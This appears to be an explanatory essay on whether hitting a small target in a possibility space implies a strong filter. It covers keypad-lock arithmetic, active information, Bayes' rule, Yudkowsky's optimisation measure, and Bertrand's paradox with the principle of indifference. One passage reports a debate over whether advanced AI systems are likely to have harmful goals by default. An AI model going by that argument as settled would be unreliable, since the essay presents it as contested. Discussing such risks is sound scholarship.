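# Why hitting a small target in a large space of possibilities needs a strong filter

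## Targets, possibilities and filters

According to a common argument, we should not expect an outcome that makes up a tiny share of the possibilities unless some process strongly favours it. Cosmologists use a version of this argument when they ask why the constants of nature fall within the narrow ranges that permit life, and biologists use another when they ask how working proteins arise among all the possible chains of amino acids. Critics question how anyone can count the possibilities in such cases, and point out that evolution and ordinary physics reach narrow outcomes without anybody aiming at them. Both sides rely on a few terms that can be defined using a lock with a four-digit code.

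A keypad lock opens for one code between 0000 and 9999. The *possibility space* is the set of outcomes that could occur, as described for the question at hand. For this lock, it contains 10,000 codes. The *target* is the part of that space that counts as success. For a thief trying to open the lock, the target is one code, but a target can contain many outcomes. If a fault made the lock open for any code ending in 7, the target would contain 1,000 codes.

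Success can also be a matter of degree. The essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from a ranking of outcomes and counts those at least as good as the one that occurred. By this method, someone who gets the second-best of eight outcomes has hit a target of two in eight, an example given in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. The statisticians Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer (2022), in *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning*, score each outcome and define the target as all those at or above a cut-off.

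A *measure* assigns a weight to each part of the possibility space. For a short finite list, the simplest measure is counting, which gives every code a weight of 1/10,000. If owners choose their own codes, it may make sense to give more weight to codes that look like birth years. Counting doesn't work for an infinite space, and people disagree about which measure should replace it. The *baseline probability*, *p*, is the target's probability under the chosen measure before any filter is considered. For the lock, *p* is 1/10,000.

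Probabilities this small are easier to handle in *bits*, where each bit is a factor of two. Halving 10,000 codes thirteen times leaves about 1.2, so singling out one code takes slightly more than thirteen halvings, or log2(10,000), which is about 13.3 bits.

A *filter* is any process that makes some outcomes more likely than they are at baseline. Selection, search, design and physical bias can all act as filters. *Filter strength* is log2(*q*/*p*), where *p* is the target's baseline probability and *q* is its probability with the filter. Suppose the thief finds a slip of paper with two codes on it, knows that one of them is right, and picks one. The chance of opening the lock rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2, a factor of 5,000, so the filter strength is about 12.3 bits. Knowing which of the two codes is right would add one more bit.

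| What the thief knows | Chance on one try (*q*) | Factor (*q*/*p*) | Filter strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0 bits |
| The last digit | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| Which four digits occur, once each, from the wear on the keys | 1 in 24 | 417 | 8.7 bits |
| Two codes, one of them right | 1 in 2 | 5,000 | 12.3 bits |
| The code | 1 | 10,000 | 13.3 bits |

*The Famine of Forte* (2016), a paper on search algorithms, interprets such figures geometrically. A search that beats the baseline by some number of bits performs like a blind draw from a space halved once for each bit. The thief with the slip is in effect drawing from two codes. A search that does worse than the baseline has negative filter strength and performs like a blind draw from a larger space.

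Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer call the same quantity "active information". They use natural logarithms instead of base two, so the slip of paper is worth about 8.5 of their units. To vary a filter's strength smoothly, they multiply the baseline probability of each outcome *x* by e^(θ*f*(*x*)), where *f*(*x*) is the outcome's score and θ sets the strength, then rescale the results so that they sum to one. If the right code scores 1 and every other code scores 0, the probability of the right code becomes e^θ/(e^θ + 9,999). This equals the baseline probability at θ = 0 and reaches one half at θ ≈ 9.2. As θ grows further, the strength approaches its maximum of 13.3 bits.

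The formula shows that a filter can be real but weak. Doubling the weight of the right code is one bit of filtering and raises that code's chance to about 2 in 10,000, so the thief will almost certainly fail.

Filter strength doesn't measure effort either. A thief who tries 5,000 different codes has an even chance of finding the right one, so his search is as strong a filter as the slip of paper. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complained, correctly, that his measure ignores the number of trials, and comparing the efficiency of two searches does require a further measure. But whether to expect a hit depends on how far the whole process raises the target's probability.

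### Four meanings of "random"

People often argue about whether a process that hit a target was random. "Random" can mean uniform, unpredictable, uncaused or undirected, and a process can have some of these properties without the others.

A process is *uniform* if it gives every outcome the same probability. Tossing a coin with a two-thirds probability of heads is not uniform, but each result may still happen by chance, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* points out.

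Whether a process is *unpredictable* depends on what somebody knows. A computer's pseudorandom number generator, for example, starts from a number called a seed, perhaps the time on the computer's clock, and works out every later digit by a fixed rule. Someone who knows the rule and the seed can predict each digit, but anyone else may see no pattern. The philosopher Antony Eagle argues in *Randomness is Unpredictability* (2005) that unpredictability best captures the ordinary idea of randomness.

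An outcome is *uncaused*, in the loose sense common in these arguments, if nothing earlier settled which outcome would occur. The best candidates come from quantum physics. On the orthodox account, if a particle has a definite spin along one axis and a physicist measures its spin along a perpendicular axis, each of the two possible results has probability one half, and no earlier fact about the particle determines which one occurs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, philosophers have tended to confuse determinism, the opposite idea, with predictability.

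The baker's transformation from chaos theory shows why that is a mistake. It stretches a square to twice its width and half its height, cuts off the right half, stacks it on top of the left, and repeats. Each position of a point in the square follows exactly from the one before. Yet for almost every starting point, the record of whether the point lies in the left or the right half behaves like a series of fair coin tosses.

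A process is *undirected* with respect to a target if it makes that target no more likely than the baseline does. Its filter strength for the target is then zero. For example, a thief might try to open every four-digit lock with the last four digits of his own phone number. His entry has a cause, and anyone who knows the number can predict it. But his phone number is unconnected to the code, so he is no more likely to open the lock than a thief who guesses blindly. *Chance versus Randomness* gives a similar example from statistics, in which a researcher who wants a fair sample of incomes could pick everybody whose minute of birth ends in 7. The rule is fixed, but it is undirected with respect to income as long as birth minutes are unrelated to income.

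The definition of an undirected process does not depend on whether a fully determined entry, which either opens the lock or doesn't, can have a probability other than 1 or 0. Emery, in *Chance and Determinism*, describes the view that it can't as very intuitive, but adds that more and more philosophers reject it. On either view, 1 in 10,000 can be how strongly someone who doesn't know the code should expect the phone number to open the lock, or the share of locks it would open if their codes were spread evenly over all the possibilities.

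Processes that are unpredictable but still directed at a target are just as common. The thief with the slip of paper might toss a fair coin to choose between the two codes. His choice is then uniform and unpredictable, but the process as a whole is still directed at the target by 12.3 bits. Directedness also depends on which target is meant. The thief who enters the last four digits of his phone number has a perfect filter for those digits, but no filter for the code that opens the lock.

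### Why the target must not depend on the outcome

Suppose a machine draws a four-digit code fairly and displays 4816. Every code had the same 1 in 10,000 chance, so any result would have been equally improbable. Improbability alone is therefore not evidence that anything favoured 4816.

Overlooking this is usually called the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, after a man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around each bullet hole. Bayesian Spectacles' *Origin of the Texas Sharpshooter* traces the story to the logician John Venn, who in 1866 described a man who fired at a barn door without aiming at any particular spot, chalked a small target centred on the bullet hole, and then showed it off.

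Epidemiologists face the problem when they study disease clusters. Decision Science News's *The Texas sharpshooter story* quotes a 1977 paper by Seymour Grufferman about reported clusters of leukaemia. Investigators had noticed two or more cases in one place and then chosen the area and period that made the cluster look tightest. Grufferman accepted that such clusters show that cases can occur close together, but he thought they could not show whether anything more than chance had brought them together.

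A related error is to forget the misses. Cicero remarked in 44 BC that anyone who shoots at a mark all day will sometimes hit it. His archer chooses the target before shooting, so an observer can correct the error by including the number of shots in the calculation. This correction doesn't work for the man with the chalk, because every shot he takes counts as a hit.

The target must be independent of the outcome, so Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer ask for an "independent specification". Naming the target before the outcome occurs is safer but not always necessary. The owner's code is an independent target even if the thief learns it only after guessing. A ranking of outcomes can also serve as the target, provided nobody adjusts it to favor the result.

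Simple patterns are a harder case. If the machine displays 7777, most people will feel that something is odd, although 7777 is as probable as 4816. Thomas Icard, a philosopher at Stanford, explains that in one mathematical sense an object is random to the extent that it has no short description, and that a chance process can produce an object that is not random in this sense. Only ten of the 10,000 codes repeat a single digit, and anyone could have described that group without seeing the display, so it is a real target with a baseline probability of 1 in 1,000. But an observer who would have been equally struck by a palindrome such as 4884, or a run such as 3456, should count those codes too, which makes the target more than 100 codes.

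### Bayes' rule in odds form

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a hit on an independent target should change somebody's mind. The rule's simplest form uses odds. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if a rival is. The University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule* states that the odds after seeing the evidence (the posterior odds) equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds beforehand (the prior odds).

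Suppose a thief opens the lock on the first try, and he either had the slip with two codes or guessed blindly. Before the attempt, a guard put the odds that he had the slip at 1 to 1,000. The lock opens with probability 1/2 if he had the slip and 1/10,000 if he guessed, so the likelihood ratio is 5,000. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 5 to 1, or a probability of about 83 per cent that the thief had the slip.

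The likelihood ratio in this calculation equals *q*/*p*. Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer show more generally that when the only evidence is that the target was hit, active information is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between "the filter was at work" and "only the baseline was at work". A hit therefore gives 12.3 bits of support for a 12.3-bit filter. Whether that is enough depends on the prior odds. If the guard had started at 1 to 1,000,000, the same hit would have left the odds at 1 to 200.

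The rule compares two hypotheses, so a low probability under one doesn't show which the evidence favours unless we also know the probability under the other. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined a result of only 10 bits in a case where any optimiser present would achieve at least 100. Blind chance reaches 10 bits only once in 1,024 tries, but the result is still evidence against an optimiser, because an optimiser would have done far better.

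Bayes' rule also shows the error in choosing a target after seeing the result. After the machine displayed 4816, an observer might suspect that somebody had rigged it to show exactly that code. The likelihood ratio in favour of this suspicion is 10,000. But before the draw, the observer had no more reason to suspect rigging for 4816 than for any other code. If the prior odds that the machine was rigged to show some particular code were 1 to 1,000, the odds that it was rigged to show 4816 were 1 to 10,000,000. Multiplying by 10,000 gives odds of 1 to 1,000, the same as the odds of rigging before the draw.

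## The case that a hit on a small target needs a strong filter

The argument has four steps:

1. Somebody fixes the target without looking at the outcome.
2. The target's baseline probability, *p*, is tiny.
3. A process hits the target with probability *q* only if it favours the target by a factor of *q*/*p* over the baseline.
4. So anyone who expects a hit needs grounds for thinking that such a process is at work and that it favours this target.

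Step 3 follows from the definitions of *p* and *q*, so a critic can accept it without conceding any disputed point. It also determines how strong the filter must be. For a hit to be more likely than not, *q* must be above one half, so the process must favour the target by a factor of more than 1/(2*p*). For the four-digit lock, that factor is 5,000, or 12.3 bits. For a target with a baseline probability of one in a billion, it is 500 million, or 28.9 bits.

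Step 4 concerns what an observer should believe, and observers often don't know whether a filter is operating. Suppose an observer gives probability *c* to a filter that hits the target with probability *q*, and 1 − *c* to the baseline alone. Her probability for a hit is then *cq* + (1 − *c*)*p*. If a guard thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that a thief holds the slip with two codes, he should put the chance of the lock opening at 1/10 × 1/2 plus 9/10 × 1/10,000, or about 5 per cent. Blind luck accounts for less than 0.01 percentage points of that. When *p* is this small, an observer can expect a hit only if *c* and *q* are both above about one half.

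### Expecting a miss, and the burden of proof

Some people conclude from these steps that we should expect a miss. Others draw the weaker conclusion that the burden of proof is on whoever expects a hit.

The strong conclusion doesn't follow from the four steps alone. Suppose a woman carrying shopping bags walks up to a house at six in the evening and types four digits into the keypad. A passer-by who doesn't know the code can accept that the target is fixed and has a baseline probability of 1 in 10,000. He should still expect the door to open, because most people who do this live in the house. To expect a miss, he would also need the premise that a strong enough filter for this target is unlikely to be present.

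In some settings, the premise that there is no strong filter is easy to defend. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that intelligence can't influence fair roulette, helps slightly at blackjack, and matters a great deal in chess and Go. Someone who bets on a single number at a fair roulette table should therefore expect to lose, since the wheel leaves no room for a filter. A guard has less reason to assume that a thief has no filter if he just hasn't noticed a slip of paper, especially if he hasn't searched the thief's pockets.

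Ignorance can also support the strong conclusion, if we don't know which outcomes the filter favours. One defender of the argument, in an online discussion, imagined a player about to roll a many-sided die that is labelled as loaded and has a strange symbol on each side. An onlooker first believes that one particular symbol brings disaster, then learns that every symbol except one does. The defender argued that she should now expect disaster, even though she knows that the symbols aren't equally likely. This is right as long as she has no idea which symbol the loading favours. If she learned that the player had carved the die himself and wanted to survive, she would have a reason to expect the safe symbol.

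The weak conclusion requires less, but it still requires the baseline to be the proper starting point for someone who has no evidence about filters, so that anyone who departs from it must give a reason. Someone could instead start from how often people who type a code into a front door get in. Whoever expected the woman with the shopping to fail would then have the burden of proof.

The burden can also be light, because the strength of a filter and the evidence needed to believe in it are different quantities, although both are measured in bits. A resident who knows the code is a 13.3-bit filter. Suppose the passer-by starts with even odds that the woman lives in the house, and residents are eight times as likely as strangers to arrive with shopping. Seeing the bags gives him three bits of evidence and moves his odds to 8 to 1. Three bits are enough because residents are an ordinary kind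 of visitor and know this particular code.

The calculation changes if nothing ties the filter to the target, as with the thief who enters the last four digits of his phone number. An observer would need about 13.3 bits of evidence connecting those digits to the lock to reach even odds that they open it. This is why the last clause of step 4 requires grounds for thinking that the process favours *this* target. Theorems about biased search processes give a related result.

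A person can meet the burden without knowing how the filter works. Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of her turns, but he can confidently predict that they will arrive at the airport because he knows that she wants to go there and can drive there.

### Scoring outcomes and singling out hypotheses

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky scores an outcome by the share of the possibility space that ranks at least as high, expressed in bits. An outcome in the best millionth of the space scores about 20 bits. He remarks that randomly rearranging the letters of a book would take far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's, so such a play scores far more than 40 bits.

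The score doesn't depend on how much the outcome matters. Yudkowsky imagines a switch with two settings, one that saves the world and one that destroys it. If nobody knows how the switch is set, forcing it into the right position scores one bit.

This score differs from filter strength because it describes the outcome of one attempt, and a process can get a high score by luck. A thief who guesses blindly and happens to open the lock scores 13.3 bits, although his filter strength is zero. The two figures agree only when the process was certain to reach an outcome at least that good. To score a plan instead of a single result, Yudkowsky suggests working out its probable consequences, or measuring them repeatedly, and then finding how few of the possible plans have an expected value as high. He concedes that nobody can calculate exact scores for most real problems, and offers the measure as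 an ideal for judging rougher methods.

In two essays from the previous year, Yudkowsky had applied the same count to hypotheses. In them, the possibilities are candidate answers to a question, the target is the correct answer, and the filter is evidence. *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* (2007) describes a lottery in which players match six numbers drawn from seventy. One of the 131,115,985 possible tickets wins. Yudkowsky imagines a black box that always beeps for the winning ticket and beeps for a losing ticket one time in four. A beep therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4, or two bits, and the bits from independent boxes add up.

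| Boxes | Evidence if all of them beep | Losing tickets that would pass, on average | Chance that a ticket picked at random is the winner, if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 32,778,996 | 1 in 32,778,997 |
| 2 | 4 bits | 8,194,749 | 1 in 8,194,750 |
| 10 | 20 bits | 125 | 1 in 126 |
| 14 | 28 bits | 0.49 | about 67 per cent |
| 17 | 34 bits | 0.008 | about 99 per cent |

The row for ten boxes illustrates the mistake Yudkowsky most wants to prevent, which is feeling sure of winning because a ticket makes all ten boxes beep. A losing ticket has only about a one in a million chance of doing so, but there are 131 million losing tickets, so about 125 of them would pass the same test. (The essay gives 131 because it rounds the chance to exactly one in a million.) Even if a losing ticket had only a one in 131 million chance of passing, on average one would still pass along with the winner,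 so a ticket that passed would have only an even chance of winning.

The evidence needed therefore grows with the number of alternatives, with how improbable the answer was beforehand compared with its rivals, and with the confidence required. The woman at the front door needed little evidence in her favour because the passer-by already had a reason to connect residents with that code. Before any box beeps, nobody has a reason to favour one lottery ticket over another, so the beeps must provide all the evidence for picking out the winning ticket.

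*Einstein's Arrogance* (2007) extends the point to the stage before anyone tests a theory. If there are 100 million possible hypotheses, it takes about 27 bits of evidence to make one of them more probable than all the rest together. A test with a one in a million chance of passing a false hypothesis would leave about a hundred candidates. Yudkowsky argues that scientists need most of their evidence just to pick out the right hypothesis for attention, though they usually think of evidence as something they gather to confirm a hunch. The same limit applies to intuition, because a brain that holds only 19 bits of evidence can't reliably find a target that takes 20.

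### Reasoning backwards from a hit

By the same argument, once a small target has been hit, the hit is itself evidence of a filter. Yudkowsky describes his score as a measure of how surprising the outcome would be if there were no optimisation process, so a high score is strong evidence of one.

The same calculation can be used to predict a hit and to explain one. The guard who put the odds that the thief had the slip at 1 to 1,000 should have estimated the chance of the lock opening at about 6 in 10,000, with 5 of the 6 coming from the slip and 1 from luck. He was right to expect a miss, but if the lock did open, he would also be right to conclude that the thief probably had the slip.

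Yudkowsky reasons backwards in this way about Einstein. In 1919, the astronomer Arthur Eddington led expeditions to observe a solar eclipse and test a prediction of general relativity. When a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the observations disagreed with his theory, he answered, "Then I would feel sorry for the good Lord. The theory is correct." Yudkowsky finds this less arrogant than it sounds, because Einstein had picked the right equations out of a vast space and so must already have had enough evidence to locate them. It would be a strange coincidence if he had only just enough, say 29.5 bits for a theory that took 29.3 bits to locate. That would have justified only slightly better than even odds. He probably had far more, and so had good reason to be sure.

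The economist Robin Hanson replied that most theorists wrongly believe they are right, so Einstein could have used the same process as they did and been lucky. Another commenter guessed that for every physicist whose hunch led to the right branch of mathematics, dozens or hundreds of others had chosen a different branch.

Yudkowsky's own figures show how much this objection matters. Suppose a theorist has 20 bits of evidence about a question with 100 million possible answers. About a hundred candidates remain, so a random pick has a 1 per cent chance of being right. If a hundred theorists each pick independently, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one finds the right answer, even though the evidence justified only 1 per cent confidence in each pick.

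The odds that a successful theorist was well informed rather than lucky depend on how common well-informed theorists are. Suppose that one theorist in 50 has enough evidence to be certain, and that the others have 20 bits each. Out of 5,000 theorists, 100 will then be right because of their evidence and about 49 by luck, so the odds are about 2 to 1 that a successful theorist was well informed. If only one in 1,000 has enough evidence, the odds are about 10 to 1 that a successful theorist was lucky. Einstein's success raises the probability that he had strong evidence, but it can't settle the matter without some estimate of how often theorists have it. His earlier success with special relativity, which one commenter mentioned, is further evidence of what kind of theorist he was.

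Reasoning backwards from a result to a filter is harder still when nobody knows what the target was. Yudkowsky asks how we could tell whether a random-looking series of 30 coin tosses came out as it did because some mind wanted that exact series. He answers by comparing the lengths of two descriptions. Writing down the results takes 30 bits. Saying that a mind wanted this series also takes 30 bits to specify the series, plus the bits needed to describe the mind, so the second description is no shorter. If another 30 tosses then produce the same series, the hypothesis accounts for them without any additional bits. Evidence used to work out a filter's target can't also confirm that the filter exists.

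A hit is also evidence for any filter that would have produced it, and that filter needn't be a mind. Yudkowsky observes that if a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads explains nothing more than saying that it always does. One reader joked that his measure of optimisation gave believers in intelligent design a new argument, since a universe highly optimised for life would imply an agent that optimised it. That inference would need evidence that distinguishes an agent from other processes that could produce the same result.

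### The distant planet

The defender who imagined the loaded die also gave the example of the Earth-sized planet in the Milky Way that is farthest from us. We know almost nothing about its surface, but we can be very confident that a map of it doesn't look like a map of Earth, because maps like Earth's are a very small part of the space of possible maps. Nature doesn't draw planets at random from this space, but that makes no difference to the conclusion. It also makes little difference that the only Earth-sized planet whose map we know in detail is Earth itself.

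Suppose that a crude match between another planet's map and Earth's depended on only 30 independent features, such as whether there is land or sea at a given place, and that each was equally likely to go either way. The baseline probability of a match would be about one in a billion. The processes that shape a planet's surface are strong filters, since they might produce a few large continents far more often than an even scatter of tiny islands. But nobody knows of a reason for them to favour the outlines of Africa and South America on another planet. We also have some idea of how coastlines can vary, so it is reasonable to expect a miss here.

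The defender used the planet to argue that harmless goals are a very small region in the space of goals an advanced AI system could have, so the burden of proof should fall on whoever expects such a system to be safe by default. The critic rejected this because nobody understands the space of goal-like behaviour nearly well enough to say that everything outside a very small region leads to disaster. The critic also thought the reasoning was circular, because it assumed from the start that goals are unbounded unless something special limits them. The defender denied that it was circular, but accepted that their disagreement partly depended on this point and admitted there was a good chance of being wrong about it.

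They also disagreed about the starting point the weak conclusion requires. The critic suggested the record of earlier technology, in which people mostly build things that do what they want. The defender answered that one could equally start from the record of invasive species, which tend to displace the species already there. But the defender agreed that a detailed theory would be better than an argument about burdens of proof. Geologists who understood how continents drift, for example, could estimate how probable each kind of map is instead of relying on the size of a region.

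The critic's reply challenges step 2 but not steps 3 and 4. Even if someone who expects a hit has to give evidence of a filter, someone who calls the target small has to say what the space is and how to measure it. A crude account is enough for coastlines, but the critic complained that nobody had even that for goals.

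## The objection that "small" depends on how possibilities are counted

The critic can make the same complaint about any possibility space, not just the space of goals. A target has no baseline probability until somebody chooses a measure, so the claim in step 2 that this probability is tiny means nothing until somebody justifies that choice.

People often justify equal weighting by the *principle of indifference*, which gives possibilities equal probability when we know of nothing that favours any of them. The principle works well for a keypad, because anyone can list the 10,000 codes. But many quantities vary continuously, and we can usually describe the same outcomes using more than one such quantity. If we give equal weight to equal ranges of one quantity, we then give unequal weight to equal ranges of another.

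### Chords and cubes

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known example in the late 1880s. Draw a circle with an equilateral triangle inside it, so that all three corners touch the circle. A chord is a straight line joining two points on the circle. If someone draws a chord at random, what is the probability that it is longer than a side of the triangle? Each side passes the centre at a distance of half a radius, so a chord is longer than a side if it passes closer than that. Three ways of choosing the chord give different answers:

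- Choose two random points on the circle and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at one of the points. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its other end falls on the arc opposite that corner. The probability is 1/3.
- Choose a radius and a random point along it, then draw the chord that crosses the radius there at right angles. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies on the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
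- Choose a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies within half a radius of the centre, a region with a quarter of the circle's area. The probability is 1/4.

Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed. Nicholas Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007), rejects the midpoint method because every diameter has the same midpoint. The method therefore represents infinitely many chords by a single point, which has no area, and gives them a probability of zero. Rejecting it still leaves two answers, 1/3 and 1/2. Franz Brentano, an earlier philosopher, preferred the midpoint method and tried to correct the other two to agree with it. But when Shackel applied Brentano's correction for the radius method to the endpoint method in *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's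 Paradox* (2024), he got 1/7.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen makes the same point with simpler arithmetic. In his cube factory example, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and we know nothing else about it. If we spread the probability evenly over side lengths, the probability that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less is 1/2. A cube with a side of half a foot has a quarter of the largest face area and an eighth of the largest volume, so the answer is 1/4 if we spread the probability evenly over areas and 1/8 if we spread it evenly over volumes. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, interpret Bertrand's puzzle as a proof that such probabilities can change when we merely relabel the outcomes.

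Nothing in the principle requires us to stop at volume. If we spread the probability evenly over the *k*th power of the side length, the answer is (1/2)^*k*. The choice also changes how strong a filter seems to be. Suppose that half of the factory's cubes turn out to be small:

| Quantity given an even spread | Baseline probability of a small cube (*p*) | Filter strength if half the cubes are small |
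|---|---|---|
| Side length | 1/2 | 0 bits |
| Face area | 1/4 | 1 bit |
| Volume | 1/8 | 2 bits |
| 20th power of side length | about 10^-6 | 19 bits |
| 100th power of side length | about 10^-30 | 99 bits |

The same factory, making the same cubes, has no filter by one measure and a 99-bit filter by another. Nobody would seriously propose measuring by the 100th power, but the principle of indifference gives no reason to reject it.

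One reply is that Bertrand asked several questions at once, each with a definite answer once we know how the chord is drawn. Shackel quotes van Fraassen's objection that the principle of indifference was meant to turn an incomplete description into definite probabilities, so we no longer need it if someone has to tell us which quantity to spread evenly.

### Making any event 50/50

The same trick works on finite lists. A thief's guess at a four-digit code is either right or wrong, so someone who treats these as equally likely will give him an even chance of opening the lock. This method gives any event a probability of 1/2, since it either happens or doesn't.

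The philosopher Michael Huemer, in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009), discusses several cases in which two ways of dividing up the possibilities give different answers:

| Question | One division | Another division |
|---|---|---|
| Is the playing card in a stranger's pocket the four of clubs? | The 52 cards: 1/52 | Three, four or another rank, then club or not: 1/6 |
| Is a lamp on, if someone made sure it was on after drawing a red marble and off after drawing a blue or green one? | On or off: 1/2 | Red, blue or green: 1/3 |
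| Is an artificial brain in pain, if 100,000 of its 4 million possible states are painful? | Pain, pleasure or neither: 1/3 | The 4 million states: 1/40 |
| Did a 100-mile drive that took between one and two hours take less than an hour and a half? | Equal ranges of time: 1/2 | Equal ranges of speed: 2/3 |

Some of these divisions are plainly artificial. If one code for the lock has a probability of 1/2 because it is either right or wrong, so does every other code, and the probabilities of the 10,000 codes add up to 5,000 instead of one. Treating only one code this way would avoid the problem, but the thief has no reason to favour that code over the rest.

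Dividing the possibilities as finely as we can, and treating them all as equally probable, can make it impossible to learn from experience. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example. Suppose there are 1,000 ravens, each either black or white, and we have seen 100, all black. If every possible pattern of colours is equally probable, the chance that the remaining 900 are all black is (1/2)^900, or about 10^-271. The next raven is as likely to be white as black, however many black ones we have seen.

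We could instead give equal probability to each possible *number* of black ravens, from none to 1,000. After we see 100 black ones, the probability that all 1,000 are black is then 101/1,001, or about 10 per cent, and the probability that the next one is black is about 99 per cent. "All the ravens are black" is only one of an enormous number of patterns, but that count is a very poor guide to how probable it is.

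### Where this leaves step 2

These puzzles let a critic pose a dilemma for the defender. If the defender weights outcomes by how often the process produces them, *p* equals *q*, and a target that the process usually hits isn't small. He can instead make the target small by choosing weights that ignore the process, but then he must explain why they should guide anyone's expectations. If his only explanation is that he doesn't know what favours one outcome over another, he is relying on the principle of indifference, which will also support a measure on which the target is large.

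The lock and the lottery seem to escape the dilemma because we know a lot about them. The philosopher of science Norton observes in the teaching text *Problems for Probability* that the probabilities for dice are unambiguous because we make sure that the dice are perfect cubes and roll them vigorously. A critic can therefore accept every calculation about keypads and still object to applying the same reasoning to a space where nobody has done anything comparable to make the probabilities unambiguous.

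The problem is worse when the space is infinite. Suppose that a constant of nature could have been any whole number, and that life requires it to be 7. If each number has the same positive probability, however small, the probabilities add up to more than one. If each has a probability of zero, they add up to zero, so no uniform probability exists. We could set an upper limit, but *p* would then depend entirely on the limit. With a limit of 1,000 it is 10^-3, and with a limit of 10^30 it is 10^-30.

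One escape Shackel mentions is to drop the requirement that the probabilities of infinitely many separate alternatives add up to the probability of the whole. He calls this a severe restriction on probability theory. It also fails to rescue step 2, because although each number could then have a probability of zero, so would any finite range of numbers. If life were possible at any value of a constant up to a trillion, the target would be exactly as small as if life were possible only at 7.

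### Jaynes and the appeal to symmetry

In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that Bertrand's question has a single answer, which follows from what the question leaves out. Bertrand didn't give the size of the circle, its location or the direction the observer faces, so Jaynes reasoned that a definite answer, if there is one, can't depend on any of these. He thought we should be indifferent between *problems* that are the same in every stated respect, and stop relying on our intuitions about which *events* are equally likely.

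The observer's direction doesn't affect the lengths of chords, but the size of the circle does. Jaynes required the distribution of chords to look the same on a smaller circle with the same centre. This excludes the endpoint method and leaves a family of distributions in which the chance of a longer chord is (1/2)^*k*, where *k* can be any positive number. The radius method has *k* = 1 and the midpoint method has *k* = 2. Jaynes then required the distribution to look the same on a circle shifted slightly to one side. Only *k* = 1 meets this requirement, so the chance of a longer chord is 1/2.

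Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, also tested his prediction by standing over a five-inch circle drawn on the floor and tossing broom straws at it. The chord lengths in 128 successful tosses closely matched the prediction. Jaynes admitted that a precise machine could produce any other distribution on a given circle. But the distribution would then have to differ between neighbouring circles, and someone who can barely hit the circle lacks the skill to arrange that.

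Shackel replies that Jaynes solved a different problem. A straw can cross many overlapping circles, so the distribution for one circle has to fit the distributions for its neighbours. Bertrand asked about any circle, and his question doesn't relate the chords of one circle to those of another. Drory (2015) argues in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* that symmetry doesn't select a unique answer, since Jaynes's method can reproduce every answer that the principle of indifference gives.

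Jaynes conceded that he couldn't apply his method clearly to every problem. In one of his examples, a mixture of water and wine is at least half wine, and the problem is to find the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. Spreading probability evenly over the share of wine gives 1/2, while spreading it evenly over the ratio of water to wine gives 1/3. Jaynes suspected that the problem has too many symmetries for any answer to satisfy them all.

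Another proposal is to choose the probabilities with the greatest entropy, meaning the most spread-out ones that fit what we know. Shackel and Rowbottom argue in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle* that this does no better with the chords and creates a new paradox.

Shackel seems right about Bertrand's question as worded, but the straws still matter for step 2. The skill that Jaynes ruled out is a filter, and his measure describes what happens without it. This kind of baseline is clear, and an experimenter can check it. Shuffled cards provide another, because a dealer would need extraordinary control to keep one feature of the original order through a thorough shuffle. The defender has a harder case because nobody knows what an unskilled process for producing universes would look like.

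### Huemer's restriction

Huemer keeps the principle of indifference but limits where it applies. When two ways of describing the possibilities conflict, he gives equal probabilities to the alternatives that come first in the order of explanation. In this order, causes come before effects and parts come before wholes.

This rule settles several of his puzzles. The marble determines whether the lamp is on, so we should divide the possibilities by the colour of the marble and answer 1/3. The state of the brain determines whether it is in pain, so that answer is 1/40. How fast someone drives determines how long the journey takes, so the chance that the drive took less than an hour and a half is 2/3. We also shouldn't give the thief an even chance, because the digits he enters determine whether the lock opens, and so we should spread our probabilities over codes.

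For the ravens, Huemer's reasoning favours the measure that lets us learn. If some underlying chance explains each raven's colour, we should spread our probabilities evenly over the possible values of that chance, which again gives about 10 per cent for all 1,000 being black. He accepts that this depends on a disputed view of nature. Some philosophers hold that laws and chances merely summarise what happens. On their view the individual events come first, so his rule would have them spread their probabilities evenly over the colour patterns instead.

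We can apply the rule only if we know how the process works, and a small change in the story can reverse the answer. If the driver had decided to arrive at a particular time and adjusted her speed to suit, the duration would explain the speed, and the answer would be 1/2. Similarly, we should use length if the cube factory sets the length of a cutting blade, but volume if it pours a measured amount of metal into adjustable moulds.

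Huemer acknowledges that we often don't know the most basic level. A chemist might first spread her probabilities over arrangements of atoms, then learn that atoms have parts and have to start again. He suggests using the most basic level we know about and revising our probabilities when we discover a deeper one. This is sensible, but it means a figure such as 10^-30 can change greatly without anyone observing a hit or miss. In his later book, also called *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2024), Shackel likewise restricts the principle to a limited domain, which he derives from a more general principle about knowledge.

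### Doing without a single probability

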